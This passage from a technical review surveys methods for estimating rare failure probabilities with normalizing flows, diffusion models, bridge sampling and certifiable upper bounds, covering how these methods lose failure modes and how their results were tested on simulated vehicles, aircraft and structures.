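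Vaitl and colleagues measured both versions for a quantum particle in a potential with two wells. Here x lists the particle's position at d successive times, and the particle stays in the left well in one mode and in the right well in the other. The table gives the forward value and then the reverse value, each averaged over five training runs. "Path" marks the less noisy path gradients described earlier.

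| d | Reverse KL | Reverse KL, path | Forward KL | Forward KL, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 / 0.99 | 0.65 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.00 / 0.06 | 0.49 / 0.99 | 0.59 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.00 / 0.78 | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.98 |
| 64 | 0.00 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.93 | 0.00 / 0.92 |

In 64 dimensions, every method looked excellent by the reverse measure but failed completely by the forward one. Path gradients delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With deeper wells, standard forward-KL training already failed in 16 dimensions, while training with path gradients still reached 0.79.

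These forward-KL flows failed at 64 dimensions, while the forward-KL flow on the lattice succeeded at 512. The experiments differed in both target and training. Vaitl and colleagues trained on reweighted samples from the flow itself, which has the weakness described earlier, whereas the lattice flow was trained on target samples that covered both modes.

Early in training, a single sample often carries nearly all the weight. Vaitl and colleagues show that the path gradient then depends almost entirely on that sample. In a variant that also differentiates the estimate of Z, that sample's contribution cancels and the gradient nearly vanishes, so they suggest starting with the version that does not differentiate the estimate.

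Training with path gradients took 100,000 updates of 4,000 samples, or 400 million evaluations of S. The target samples came from ten Markov chains of 100,000 steps with 50 substeps each, or about 50 million gradient evaluations. These chains also used mirror moves to switch between the wells.

Most failure problems have no such symmetry. Plain Monte Carlo could supply independent failures, but at P_f = 10⁻⁶, producing 29 of them takes about 29 million runs. Those runs would already give an estimate of P_f with a coefficient of variation of about 19%, without any flow.

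### Collapse after a good start

A flow can also lose a mode it has already learned. Felardos, Hénin and Charpiat (2023), in *Designing losses for data-free training of normalizing flows on Boltzmann distributions*, first trained flows on target samples and then continued with the reverse KL alone. Their simplest target had 12 dimensions, one with two unequal modes and eleven that were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. After a short first stage, the flow produced samples at the bottom of both wells, but training with the reverse KL then moved them all into the larger mode. A longer first stage gave a better result, although the ratio between the modes still did not settle completely.

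A short calculation suggests why the quality of the first stage matters. Suppose the modes are well separated, mode i has a share πᵢ of the target, and the flow gives it a share λᵢ. Let Kᵢ be the reverse KL within that mode. The total is

Σ λᵢ (log(λᵢ/πᵢ) + Kᵢ),

which is smallest when λᵢ is proportional to πᵢe^(−Kᵢ). The reverse KL therefore takes probability away from modes that the flow fits badly. If the flow fits the larger mode perfectly but is half as wide as it should be in all eleven Gaussian directions of the smaller one, then K is about 3.5 for the smaller mode, and its relative share falls by a factor of about 33. Under the forward KL, the best shares are λᵢ = πᵢ however poor the fit within each mode.

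Felardos and colleagues also tried a forward KL with reweighted samples and fixed weights. They report, without showing the data, that it worked on the 12-dimensional target. On butane, a small molecule with three main shapes, it kept all three modes but in the wrong proportions, while the reverse KL lost the smaller modes. On a larger molecule, the reweighted loss became unstable too.

Adding the two losses together did not prevent the flow from collapsing, because the reverse KL dominated. This is a reason for caution about FAMIS, whose blended loss is 90% reverse KL by the end of training. However, FAMIS uses defensive samples and these experiments did not, so the result may not apply directly.

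### Annealing with an adaptive schedule

Wang and colleagues tested their adaptive annealing on the biochemical oscillator model mentioned earlier. Three gene products suppress one another in a cycle, and the data record only their total concentration. Cyclically shifting their labels leaves the total unchanged, so the eight-dimensional target has three equivalent modes. Wang and colleagues gave the algorithm no information about these modes.

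All four annealed runs in the main comparison found the three modes. Without annealing, three random starts gave three different results, and the flows did not reliably find all the modes. A fixed annealing schedule from earlier work also failed, although it worked for a Markov chain method with many interacting chains. The adaptive runs all slowed down when the annealing power β was near 0.06, which a user would have had trouble predicting.

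The fastest successful run took 470,000 model evaluations and 5.2 hours, compared with 25 million evaluations and 58 hours for the Markov chains. The schedule is still sensitive to the threshold for the effective sample size. If the threshold is too low, the flow moves on before it has learned the intermediate targets and can miss important features, but β may stop increasing if the threshold is too high.

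Wang and colleagues also computed log Z in two ways, by importance sampling from the final flow and by adding up changes along the annealing path. Comparing the two can reveal a mode lost during annealing. If the flow loses one of three equal modes, importance sampling gives two thirds of Z, which lowers the estimate of log Z by 0.41. The path estimate would stay correct in this case, because it includes the lost mode's contribution up to the loss and the remaining modes are equivalent. In the experiment, the importance sampling estimates ranged from 0.03 below the path estimates to 0.29 above them, so they showed no sign of a lost mode.

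The user can make the same comparison for a failure probability by annealing a smooth gate and keeping the intermediate samples. The gap between the estimates generally reflects the mode's share when the flow lost it, so a failure mode that becomes important only near the end of annealing may leave almost no gap.

They also discarded the samples with the largest weights until the effective sample size was as high as possible, because a few very large weights made their estimates of Z unstable. They acknowledge that this introduces bias, and it would be risky for rare failures. In the earlier example with failure above 4.5 or below −4, discarding a single heavily weighted sample from the left tail would restore a high effective sample size but remove the only evidence of the missing failure mode.

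### Moving samples between modes

*Importance Corrected Neural JKO Sampling* (Hertrich and Gruhlke, 2025) alternates between moving samples and replacing them. The moving steps minimise the reverse KL plus a penalty on the distance that samples travel. JKO stands for Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto, who introduced this kind of scheme. A strong enough penalty makes each step a convex problem, which helps prevent collapse within the step. But samples that move in small steps rarely cross from one mode to another, so the modes can end up with the wrong shares of the samples.

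The replacement steps correct the shares. Let t(x) be the target without its constant and qₖ the current density. The algorithm keeps a sample x with probability

a(x) = min(1, t(x)/(c qₖ(x)))

and otherwise replaces it with a new draw from qₖ. The new density is

qₖ₊₁(x) = qₖ(x)(1 + a(x) − ā),

where ā is the average of a. Hertrich and Gruhlke choose c so that the algorithm replaces about 20% of the samples, and they prove that the step never increases the reverse KL.

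Hertrich and Gruhlke tested their method on Gaussian mixtures with a true log Z of zero. Their estimate of log Z is lower than the true value by the reverse KL divergence. In 10, 50 and 200 dimensions, the moving steps alone gave estimates of −0.43, −0.93 and −5.2. With replacement steps, the estimates were 0.004, 0.011 and −0.056. The small positive values should not occur in theory, and Hertrich and Gruhlke attribute them to numerical effects.

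They also compared the samples directly with samples from the true target, which is a better test of coverage. On a target with eight narrow peaks, an earlier method called CRAFT had an almost perfect log Z of −0.002, but the distance between its samples and the true ones was about 2,000 times that expected between two sets of true samples. With replacement steps, the distance was close to the expected level. A benchmark for failure probabilities should probably report both measures, since a method can get log Z right even when its samples are spread incorrectly.

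Replacement needs many draws to restore a mode that the flow has almost lost. Under the formula for qₖ₊₁, one step raises the density by at most a factor of 1.2 at any point. Each step also multiplies the number of draws per final sample by 1.2, because the algorithm has to replace a fifth of them. Raising a mode's share from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 by replacement alone therefore takes at least 63 steps and about 100,000 times as many draws. The method suits modes whose shares are moderately wrong. Its moving steps also need the gradient of the target, which requires the derivative of g.

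*Flow annealed importance sampling bootstrap* (Midgley et al., 2023) combines an α-divergence with annealed importance sampling. Markov chain moves carry the flow's samples through intermediate densities towards regions the flow undersamples, and the moved samples then train the flow. The user does not have to know the modes, but the chains start from the flow's samples, so they can reach a lost mode only if the intermediate densities lead there.

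Gabrié, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2022) train a flow alongside Markov chains and use it to propose long jumps. Wang and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the user knows the modes and can start samples in each one. For rare failures, the approach could improve a proposal once the analyst has found a failure in every mode by some other method.

### Checks without target samples

The simplest check is to train the flow again from another random start, but comparing only the estimates can be misleading. If the system fails when |x| > 4 and each flow finds one tail, every restart gives half of P_f. The analyst should also compare where the failures lie, or pool the samples and use the average of the flows' densities in the weights. If the flows found different tails, pooling gives the correct total without new simulator runs. Neither method reveals the missing tail if every restart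 finds the same one, which has probability 1/16 for five restarts if each is equally likely to find either tail.

Restarts are less informative when training favours one mode. If the failure modes are unequal, the slope of g or the starting distribution may lead every run to the same one. In the 64-dimensional double well, every method's forward effective sample size, averaged over five runs, rounded to zero.

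Broad exploratory samples do not depend on the flow's training. In the example with failure above 4.5 or below −4, widening the input's standard deviation from 1 to 3 makes about 9% of draws fail on the left and 7% on the right. For each failure, the analyst can compare p(x)/q(x) with the estimate of P_f. They should be roughly equal if the flow is good, and a ratio thousands of times larger suggests a missed mode. A failure far out in the tails can also have a large ratio, even though it hardly contributes to P_f. Before making the comparison, the analyst can run a short Markov chain that samples from p within the failure region, to move the point to where p is larger.

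Subset simulation gives a second estimate of P_f and a set of failures distributed approximately like q*. In the earlier benchmarks with 100 to 300 inputs, its error was about 20%, so it could reveal the loss of half of P_f but probably not the loss of a mode containing 5%. The failures allow a sharper comparison, which adapts the coverage measure of Nicoli and colleagues:

coverage ≈ (P̂/r) × average of q(y)/p(y) over the failures y,

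where P̂ is the flow's estimate and r is the share of the flow's samples that fail. If the flow covers only the right tail in the example, P̂ is 3.40 × 10⁻⁶, r is 1, and the average is about 28,500, so the coverage is 0.097. This is the right tail's true share of P_f. The comparison needs no further simulator runs, although the failures are correlated, so a thousand of them may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

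If subset simulation has also missed the left tail, the coverage comes out as 1. This can easily happen because both methods use the values of g to search for failures. Suppose that g equals 4.5 − x for x ≥ −4 and jumps to −1 below −4. The values of g above −4 give no sign of the failures in the left tail, and a first batch of 1,000 inputs from p contains one of those failures only 3% of the time. Repeated flows and subset simulation would then usually give the same estimate, a tenth of P_f.

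A hundred broad draws would include about nine failures on the left and expose the error. But suppose that failure on either side also requires twenty other inputs to stay within one standard deviation of zero. If the analyst widens the distributions of all 21 inputs, a draw fails on the left with probability 2 × 10⁻¹³, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for an ordinary draw. The broad draws would then miss the failures in the right tail as well. Since the flow has already found those failures, the analyst can see that the broad search was too weak to rule out others.

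## Applications to simulators of vehicles, aircraft and structures

The failure probability of a realistic simulator is rarely known. An analyst can compute a reference value with plain Monte Carlo, but only if the simulator is fast enough to produce many failures. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) did this for the controller of a simulated lunar lander, which misses its landing pad with a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. They ran two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, and observed about 1,100 failures, enough to estimate the probability to within about 3%. Few projects can run this many simulations, so when an estimator misses a failure mode, the error can easily go unnoticed.

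### Sampling in the latent space of a flow

*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, by Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, trains a flow to model the distribution of the simulator's outcomes. It then uses a Gaussian mixture to search the flow's base (latent) space, rather than using the flow itself as the proposal.

In this method, x is the state that the analyst records from a simulation, such as the position and speed of a car. The analyst runs the simulator many times and fits a flow T to the recorded states by maximum likelihood. The flow's density then stands in for p, and the failure probability becomes an integral over the latent variable u:

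P_f = ∫ I(T(u)) b(u) du, with b the standard Gaussian density.

Recorded states can be very dense in one place and almost absent right next to it, so a Gaussian mixture fitted to the states themselves wastes many samples in the empty parts. Moving to the latent space helps because the density there is the same in every direction and has no gaps.

The cross-entropy method works as follows in the latent space:

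1. The user supplies a set of states for each failure mode, either failures from the training data or hand-picked corners of an unsafe region.
2. The inverse map T⁻¹ carries these states into the latent space, and an optimiser finds the smallest ellipsoid that encloses each set.
3. The limit-state function at u is the distance from u to the nearest ellipsoid, and any u inside an ellipsoid counts as a failure.
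4. The algorithm samples from the mixture and refits it as usual, with weights b(u)/q(u), until the level reaches the ellipsoids.

None of these steps requires running the simulator, because the distance to an ellipsoid can be computed with a formula. However, the user has to know the failure modes beforehand, and the answer depends on how well the flow and the ellipsoids describe them.

Kruse and colleagues tested the method on a turning robot, a racecar drifting around a corner, and an F-16 whose automatic system must pull it out of a dive. Each has an independent reference, computed from one million to ten million separate simulations and accurate to about 1%. The table compares the cross-entropy method in the latent space with the same method applied directly to the states. Errors are averages over repeated runs, with standard deviations. Coverage is the share of true failures with a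 generated sample nearby.

| System | Dimensions | Reference P_f | Error, latent space | Error, state space | Coverage, latent space | Coverage, state space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 3 | 0.0072 | +48% ± 8% | −54% ± 27% | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Racecar | 8 | 0.0062 | −4% ± 1% | −1% ± 66% | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| F-16 | 12 | 0.0043 | −61.5% ± 0.1% | −100% ± 0% | 0.59 | 0.02 |

Coverage is higher in the latent space on all three systems. On the racecar, the average error is smaller in the state space, but individual estimates there vary by 66%, so a single run in the latent space is much more reliable.

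On the F-16, 20 latent-space runs gave almost the same estimate, 61.5% below the reference, so an engineer without the reference would have trusted it. A second sampler, which moves weighted particles with Markov chains, gave an error of −61.4% in the same latent space. Since the two samplers gave nearly the same error, it probably comes from the flow or the ellipsoids, which they share. The pattern was the same on the robot, with errors of +48.0% and +47.9%.

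An ellipsoid drawn around a set of failures usually includes some safe states, which would explain the overestimate on the robot. Kruse and colleagues consider this a conservative choice. But oversized ellipsoids can't fully explain the F-16 estimate, which is too low. The ellipsoids came from a small subset of the training data and may have left out other failures, or the flow may give the failures too little density.

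None of these failures is very rare. The million F-16 simulations used to train the flow contain about 4,300 failures, enough to estimate P_f to within 1.5% without the flow. The method makes more sense when the definition of failure changes often, since the analyst can reuse the same flow. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, a million training runs would contain about one failure, so the flow's density in the failure region would be an extrapolation.

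### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, also use flows to reshape the space, but an inaccurate flow adds noise to their estimate instead of shifting it. Their method moves samples through a ladder of distributions with unnormalised densities

ρₖ(x) = p(x) exp(−βₖ max(g(x), 0)),

where β₀ = 0 and each later βₖ is larger. This is the exponential gate of NOFIS, placed at the final event and made steeper at each level. With Zₖ for the integral of ρₖ, the failure probability is

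P_f = (Z₁/Z₀)(Z₂/Z₁) … (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (share of failures in the last distribution).

At each level, the algorithm chooses the next β from the current samples so that the ratio Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ does not fall below a set fraction α. It then resamples the points according to their new weights and moves them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of g. To estimate the ratio, it compares samples from both levels:

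Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = Eₖ₋₁[√(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁)] / Eₖ[√(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ)],

where Eₖ is an average over the distribution at level k. This "bridge" estimate is noisy if the two distributions barely overlap. For example, if they are unit-variance Gaussians four units apart, 1,000 samples from each give an error of about 33%.

To increase the overlap, the algorithm trains a flow at each level that maps the current samples to something close to a standard Gaussian, then computes the ratio after mapping both levels this way. In the example, shifting both Gaussians to the same centre removes the error entirely. An invertible map does not change Zₖ if the formula includes the Jacobian determinant, so the ratio is correct on average in large samples even if the flow is badly trained. Training the flow takes no simulator runs, but computing the mapped densities takes two extra runs per sample and level. The Markov chains also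 move more easily in the reshaped space.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the number of levels is about ln P_f/ln α, as in subset simulation. They also bound the relative squared error by 2KD/N, where K is the number of levels, N is the number of samples, and D measures how poorly neighbouring levels overlap. Both results assume large samples and Markov chains that mix well. The mixing assumption fails if the chains never reach one of the failure modes. The user can estimate the error from a single run, but that estimate also relies on good mixing.

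In the tests, every method had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator queries, where one query returns both g and its gradient. The table shows errors as percentages of P_f, converted from the published squared errors over ten trials. Multilevel splitting is closely related to subset simulation.

| System | Inputs | P_f | Plain Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Bridge, no flow | Bridge with flow |
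|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing agent A | 24 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing agent B | 24 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

In MountainCar, a neural network drives a small car up a hill. Other researchers had formally verified that the network succeeds from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, and the network then failed about once in 60,000 attempts. The failure region is so thin and curved that both multilevel splitting and the bridge method without a flow did worse than plain Monte Carlo.

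In the rocket tests, a failure occurs when gusts of wind push a rocket more than 15 metres from the centre of its landing pad. The reference probabilities for MountainCar and the rockets each come from 50 million plain simulations and are accurate to between 1% and 4%. Given a reference, the mean squared error over ten trials limits how far off any single trial can have been. For Rocket 1 the mean squared error is 0.0102, so no trial was off by more than 32%. On the two corners the limit is 23%, so no trial missed a corner, because that would have halved the estimate. For MountainCar the limit is 97%, which is too loose to rule out large errors.

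The racing agents steer using camera images, and each simulation takes up to a minute. Two million reference runs produced only about 50 failures for agent A and 19 for the other, so the references are uncertain by 14% and 23%. The published errors for these agents therefore include only the variance, which would not reveal a failure mode missed in every trial. This matters most for agent A, because a plot of its failures at a less extreme threshold shows two separate groups. Comparing the average estimate with the reference would probably reveal the loss of half of P_f, even with 14% uncertainty in the reference.

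The racing simulator provides no gradients because it contains a rendering engine, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts g at new inputs from earlier runs, and used its gradient instead.

### Structures, turbine blades and surrogates

*REIN* tests its flow on benchmarks, then applies it to a thirty-four-storey building and a cantilever tube. The earlier conference paper by Dasgupta and Johnson also ends with two examples from structural mechanics. The abstracts mention no independent reference values for any of these structures, so the evidence for REIN's accuracy comes mainly from the benchmarks.

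A surrogate can supply training data when the simulator is too slow to train a flow directly. *Efficient reliability analysis with multifidelity Gaussian processes and normalizing flows* (Renganathan, 2024) combines fast and slow versions of a simulator in one Gaussian process, then trains a flow to produce the proposal. *CAMERA* (2022) describes such a surrogate, a Gaussian process that takes the inputs x and a fidelity s between 0 and 1, where s = 1 is the full simulator and lower values take less computation. A low-fidelity run therefore also improves predictions of the full simulator at nearby inputs.

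Renganathan tested the combination on synthetic functions and a gas turbine blade. He reports that the flow came closer to the optimal proposal in KL divergence and that the estimates were more accurate and less variable. The abstract gives no reference value for the blade. The accuracy claim is easier to check on a synthetic function, because the analyst can evaluate g often enough to compute a reference value.

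The surrogate can also cause the flow to miss a failure mode. If it wrongly predicts that a region is safe, the flow gets no failures there to learn from. Running the full simulator on the final samples corrects wrong predictions at those samples, but not in regions where the flow draws no samples. If the final estimate uses the surrogate alone, even very rare errors matter. With a true P_f of 10⁻⁵, misclassifying one safe input in 100,000 as a failure doubles the estimate.

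Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) also work with computer models that require extremely large amounts of computation. In *Adaptive design of experiments via normalizing flows for failure probability estimation*, they use flows to help choose which simulations to run.

### Diffusion models trained to sample failures

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until a realistic sample remains. Delecki and colleagues train one to generate disturbances, such as sensor noise, that make a control system fail. The model also takes a desired value of g as input, so the user can request samples at a given distance from failure.

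Training begins with disturbances drawn from p. In each round, the algorithm uses the model to generate disturbances for values of g spread evenly between the current level and failure, and simulates them. It then sets the next level from the best 30% or 50% of the new samples, as in the cross-entropy method, and retrains the model on stored samples near failure. The method needs no gradients of the simulator.

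The five test problems have between 2 and 1,200 inputs, and each has 1,000 true failures from plain Monte Carlo as a reference. On the 1,200-input F-16 problem, the diffusion model reached a coverage of 0.98, compared with 0.34 for the cross-entropy method with two Gaussians. On the lunar lander, it reached 0.88, while the cross-entropy method produced no failures. Training used 100,000 simulations in both cases.

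A reinforcement-learning method that searches for the most likely failure had a failure rate of 91% on the lander, higher than the diffusion model's 67%. But its coverage was only 0.03, because it kept producing nearly the same failure.

The two-corner example of Sinha and colleagues is the simplest of the five problems. Delecki and colleagues list its failure probability as 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, but the exact value is 3.64 × 10⁻⁶, so the exponent is probably a misprint.

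A model with good coverage can also have the wrong proportions of the modes. The training uses no importance weights, so the model's shares can drift away from those of q*. Coverage here is the fraction of true failures that have a generated sample nearer than their fifth-nearest true neighbour. With 1,000 true and 1,000 generated samples, a perfect model would score about 0.97 on average, and a model that gave one of two equal modes only half its proper share would still score about 0.93.

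Delecki and colleagues do not estimate P_f. To do so by importance sampling, they would need the density q(x) of each sample, which for a diffusion model is an integral over every path from noise to x. With 1,200 inputs and, say, 100 steps, the integral has 120,000 variables. One can instead rewrite the model as a differential equation and track the density along the sample's path, but computing the exact change in density at each step takes about as many derivative evaluations as there are inputs, and faster approximations make the importance weights inexact.

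Another option avoids the integral by giving a weight to the whole path x₀, …, x_K, where x₀ is the finished sample:

weight = p(x₀) r(x₁, …, x_K | x₀)/q(x₀, …, x_K).

Here r is the known process that adds noise to a sample, and q is now the joint density of the path. The estimate is unbiased if q is positive wherever the numerator is positive and the sample fails. It needs no extra simulator runs, but differences between r and the learned path make the weights more uneven. Flows avoid this problem because each x comes from exactly one u.

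*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also compares generated failures with failures from plain Monte Carlo. Its diffusion model draws sensor noise to cause collisions, with a failure rate of up to 21%. In one traffic scenario, the cross-entropy method had a higher failure rate, but comparison with the Monte Carlo failures showed that it undersampled two groups of failures and oversampled a third that was relatively rare in reality.

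### An upper bound instead of an estimate

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) aim for an estimate that is unlikely to be too low, even if it may be much too high. They argue that overestimating the probability of an accident is less dangerous than underestimating it. They also prove that a proposal distribution covering only one of two failure tails can give an estimate that is too low, even though its observed error looks acceptable.

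Arief and colleagues' method assumes that the failure region is orthogonally monotone, meaning that if x fails, any x′ at least as large in every coordinate also fails. For example, if a bridge collapses under certain loads, it also collapses when any of the loads increases. The method also requires Gaussian inputs, although they expect it to extend to other light-tailed distributions.

Under this assumption, each safe simulation implies that a whole box of inputs is safe. For example, if a structure survives loads of 3 and 2, it survives every pair of loads up to those values. All failures must lie outside the union of these boxes, so the region outside is an outer approximation of the failure region, and its probability is an upper bound on P_f.

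The method has two stages. In the first, it collects samples with any rare-event sampler, even a poor one, and trains a neural network to separate safe inputs from failures. It then adjusts the network's threshold until every input classified as safe lies inside the boxes. The remaining inputs form a larger outer region with a simpler boundary. In the second stage, the method finds the region's dominating points, which are its most likely points in each direction, and centres a Gaussian on each. In the two-tailed example |x| > 4, these points are 4 and −4. Importance sampling with this mixture then estimates the probability of the outer region. This stage needs no further simulations because the network classifies the samples.

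Arief and colleagues prove that, for any chosen ε and δ, the estimate is at least (1 − ε)P_f with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples required grows only as a power of ln(1/P_f). A poorly trained network makes the bound looser but does not invalidate it.

In the two-dimensional test, the failure probability is as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ in one setting. The reference value comes from 50,000 importance samples drawn with full knowledge of the failure region. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of the two dominating points and underestimated the probability by about half, although its observed error was usually below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The new method used the samples from the single-Gaussian run and still gave valid upper and lower bounds. Using the boxes directly, without a network, made the upper bound up to 100 times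 looser.

In the driving test, an autonomous car follows a human-driven car for 60 seconds, and 15 Gaussian inputs set the leading driver's acceleration. There is no independent reference value for the crash rate, and plain Monte Carlo produced no crash. Two other methods without guarantees gave higher estimates than the single-Gaussian method and multilevel splitting, so Arief and colleagues concluded that the latter two were too low. They also report that 1,000 simulations, or about 400 seconds of computing, are enough to assess whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸, and estimate that plain Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a later paper, presents the same framework and again tests it on driving algorithms.

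The main objection is that complex systems may not be monotone, and Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds. They describe even the driving example as only close to monotone. In a control system, a second disturbance can cancel the first, so a larger input may prevent a failure. They suggest learning a latent space in which the failure region is monotone, but leave this for future work.

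Having many inputs causes another difficulty. The limit on how far the learned region can exceed the true one contains a term that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/D), where n is the number of first-stage samples and D is the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, halving this term takes about 33,000 times as many samples. The basic version also assumes that all failures have positive inputs. If inputs of either sign matter, a direct extension would treat each combination of signs separately, which means 32,768 combinations for 15 inputs.

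The two-disc problem from the NOFIS tests shows how wrong the bound can be without monotonicity. The disc centred at (3.8, 3.8) has a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, but the system is safe again beyond it. A single safe run at (6, 6) would therefore certify the whole box below that point as safe, including the disc. The supposed upper bound for positive inputs could then fall to about 10⁻⁹, more than 2,000 times too low. The mistake would be detected only if the first stage had drawn a sample from the disc, which would reveal a failure inside the certified box.
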